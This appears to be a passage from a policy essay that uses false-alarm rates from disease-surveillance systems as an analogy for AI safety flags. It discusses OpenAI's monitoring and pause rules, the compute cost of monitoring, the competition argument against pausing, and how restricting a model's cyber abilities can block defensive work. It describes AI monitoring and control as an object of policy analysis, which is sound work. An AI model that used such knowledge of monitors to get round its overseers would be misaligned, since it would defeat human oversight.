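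Results varied widely between studies, from 0.06 to 0.95, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled figure runs from 0.14 to 0.66. A text-message system in Yemen had a positive predictive value of up to 95 percent. A community-based system that looked for Ebola in Sierra Leone had a value of 5.6 percent and detected only about 30 percent of cases, so a system can raise many false alarms and still miss most cases.

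The average itself may also be unreliable. A single author selected the studies and extracted the data without registering the plan in advance. One of the pooled figures, from an Austrian system, seems to be the share of observations that set off an alarm rather than the share of alarms that were correct. Leaving that study out raises the average to 0.43 and widens the range to 0.16 to 0.75. The safest conclusion is that these systems often raise many false alarms, but the rate depends heavily on the disease and the design.

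Even the worst of these rates can be worth tolerating. At a positive predictive value of 36 percent, there are about 1.8 false alarms for every correct one, and at 5.6 percent there are about 17. If checking an alarm takes an hour and a missed Ebola case could start a chain of infections, 17 needless checks are worth doing to catch one case. But this assumes that staff keep checking, and Zhang warns that false alarms can overwhelm them. The review measures how often alarms were wrong but not how often people ignored them, so it can't show how many false alarms are too many.

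OpenAI's new monitoring rules partly address this problem. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Ignoring an alarm therefore breaks a rule, which helps prevent quiet neglect. But if false alarms became common, staff would be under pressure to clear them too quickly.

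### Cost and needless restriction

OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 gives a rare indication of how much time and computing power precautions take. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. These figures combine the responses to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra, so they don't show how much a single flag would require. They also measure safeguards, which can take far more time and computing power than the investigation that led to them.

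Evaluators should therefore apply the threshold rule separately to close examination, monitoring and pausing. Examining a capability closely is a relatively small burden, so a small probability of harm can justify it. Monitoring is a larger burden and a pause is larger still, so each needs a higher probability or a larger potential harm. An evaluator who treats every flag as a reason to pause will either pause too often or become reluctant to flag anything.

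Competition can make pausing riskier. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument against some unilateral pauses, although it comes from a company with a commercial interest in not pausing. It is a weak argument against cheap tests, audits or records of dismissed warnings, which would hardly slow a company down.

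Safeguards can also block useful work. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If attackers have other AI tools, keeping a strong model from defenders could increase the harm. *C* should include the loss of this defensive work, which makes a blanket restriction harder to justify than if *C* counted only the price of computing power.

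Giving trusted users wider access reduces the problem. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse already include exemptions for such users, and OpenAI lists access based on trust among its possible safeguards. But a small hospital or an independent security researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company. A developer can loosen access limits as evidence comes in, but it can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded. A capability that looks only slightly worrying therefore deserves a closer look before the weights are released than before a release the developer can reverse.
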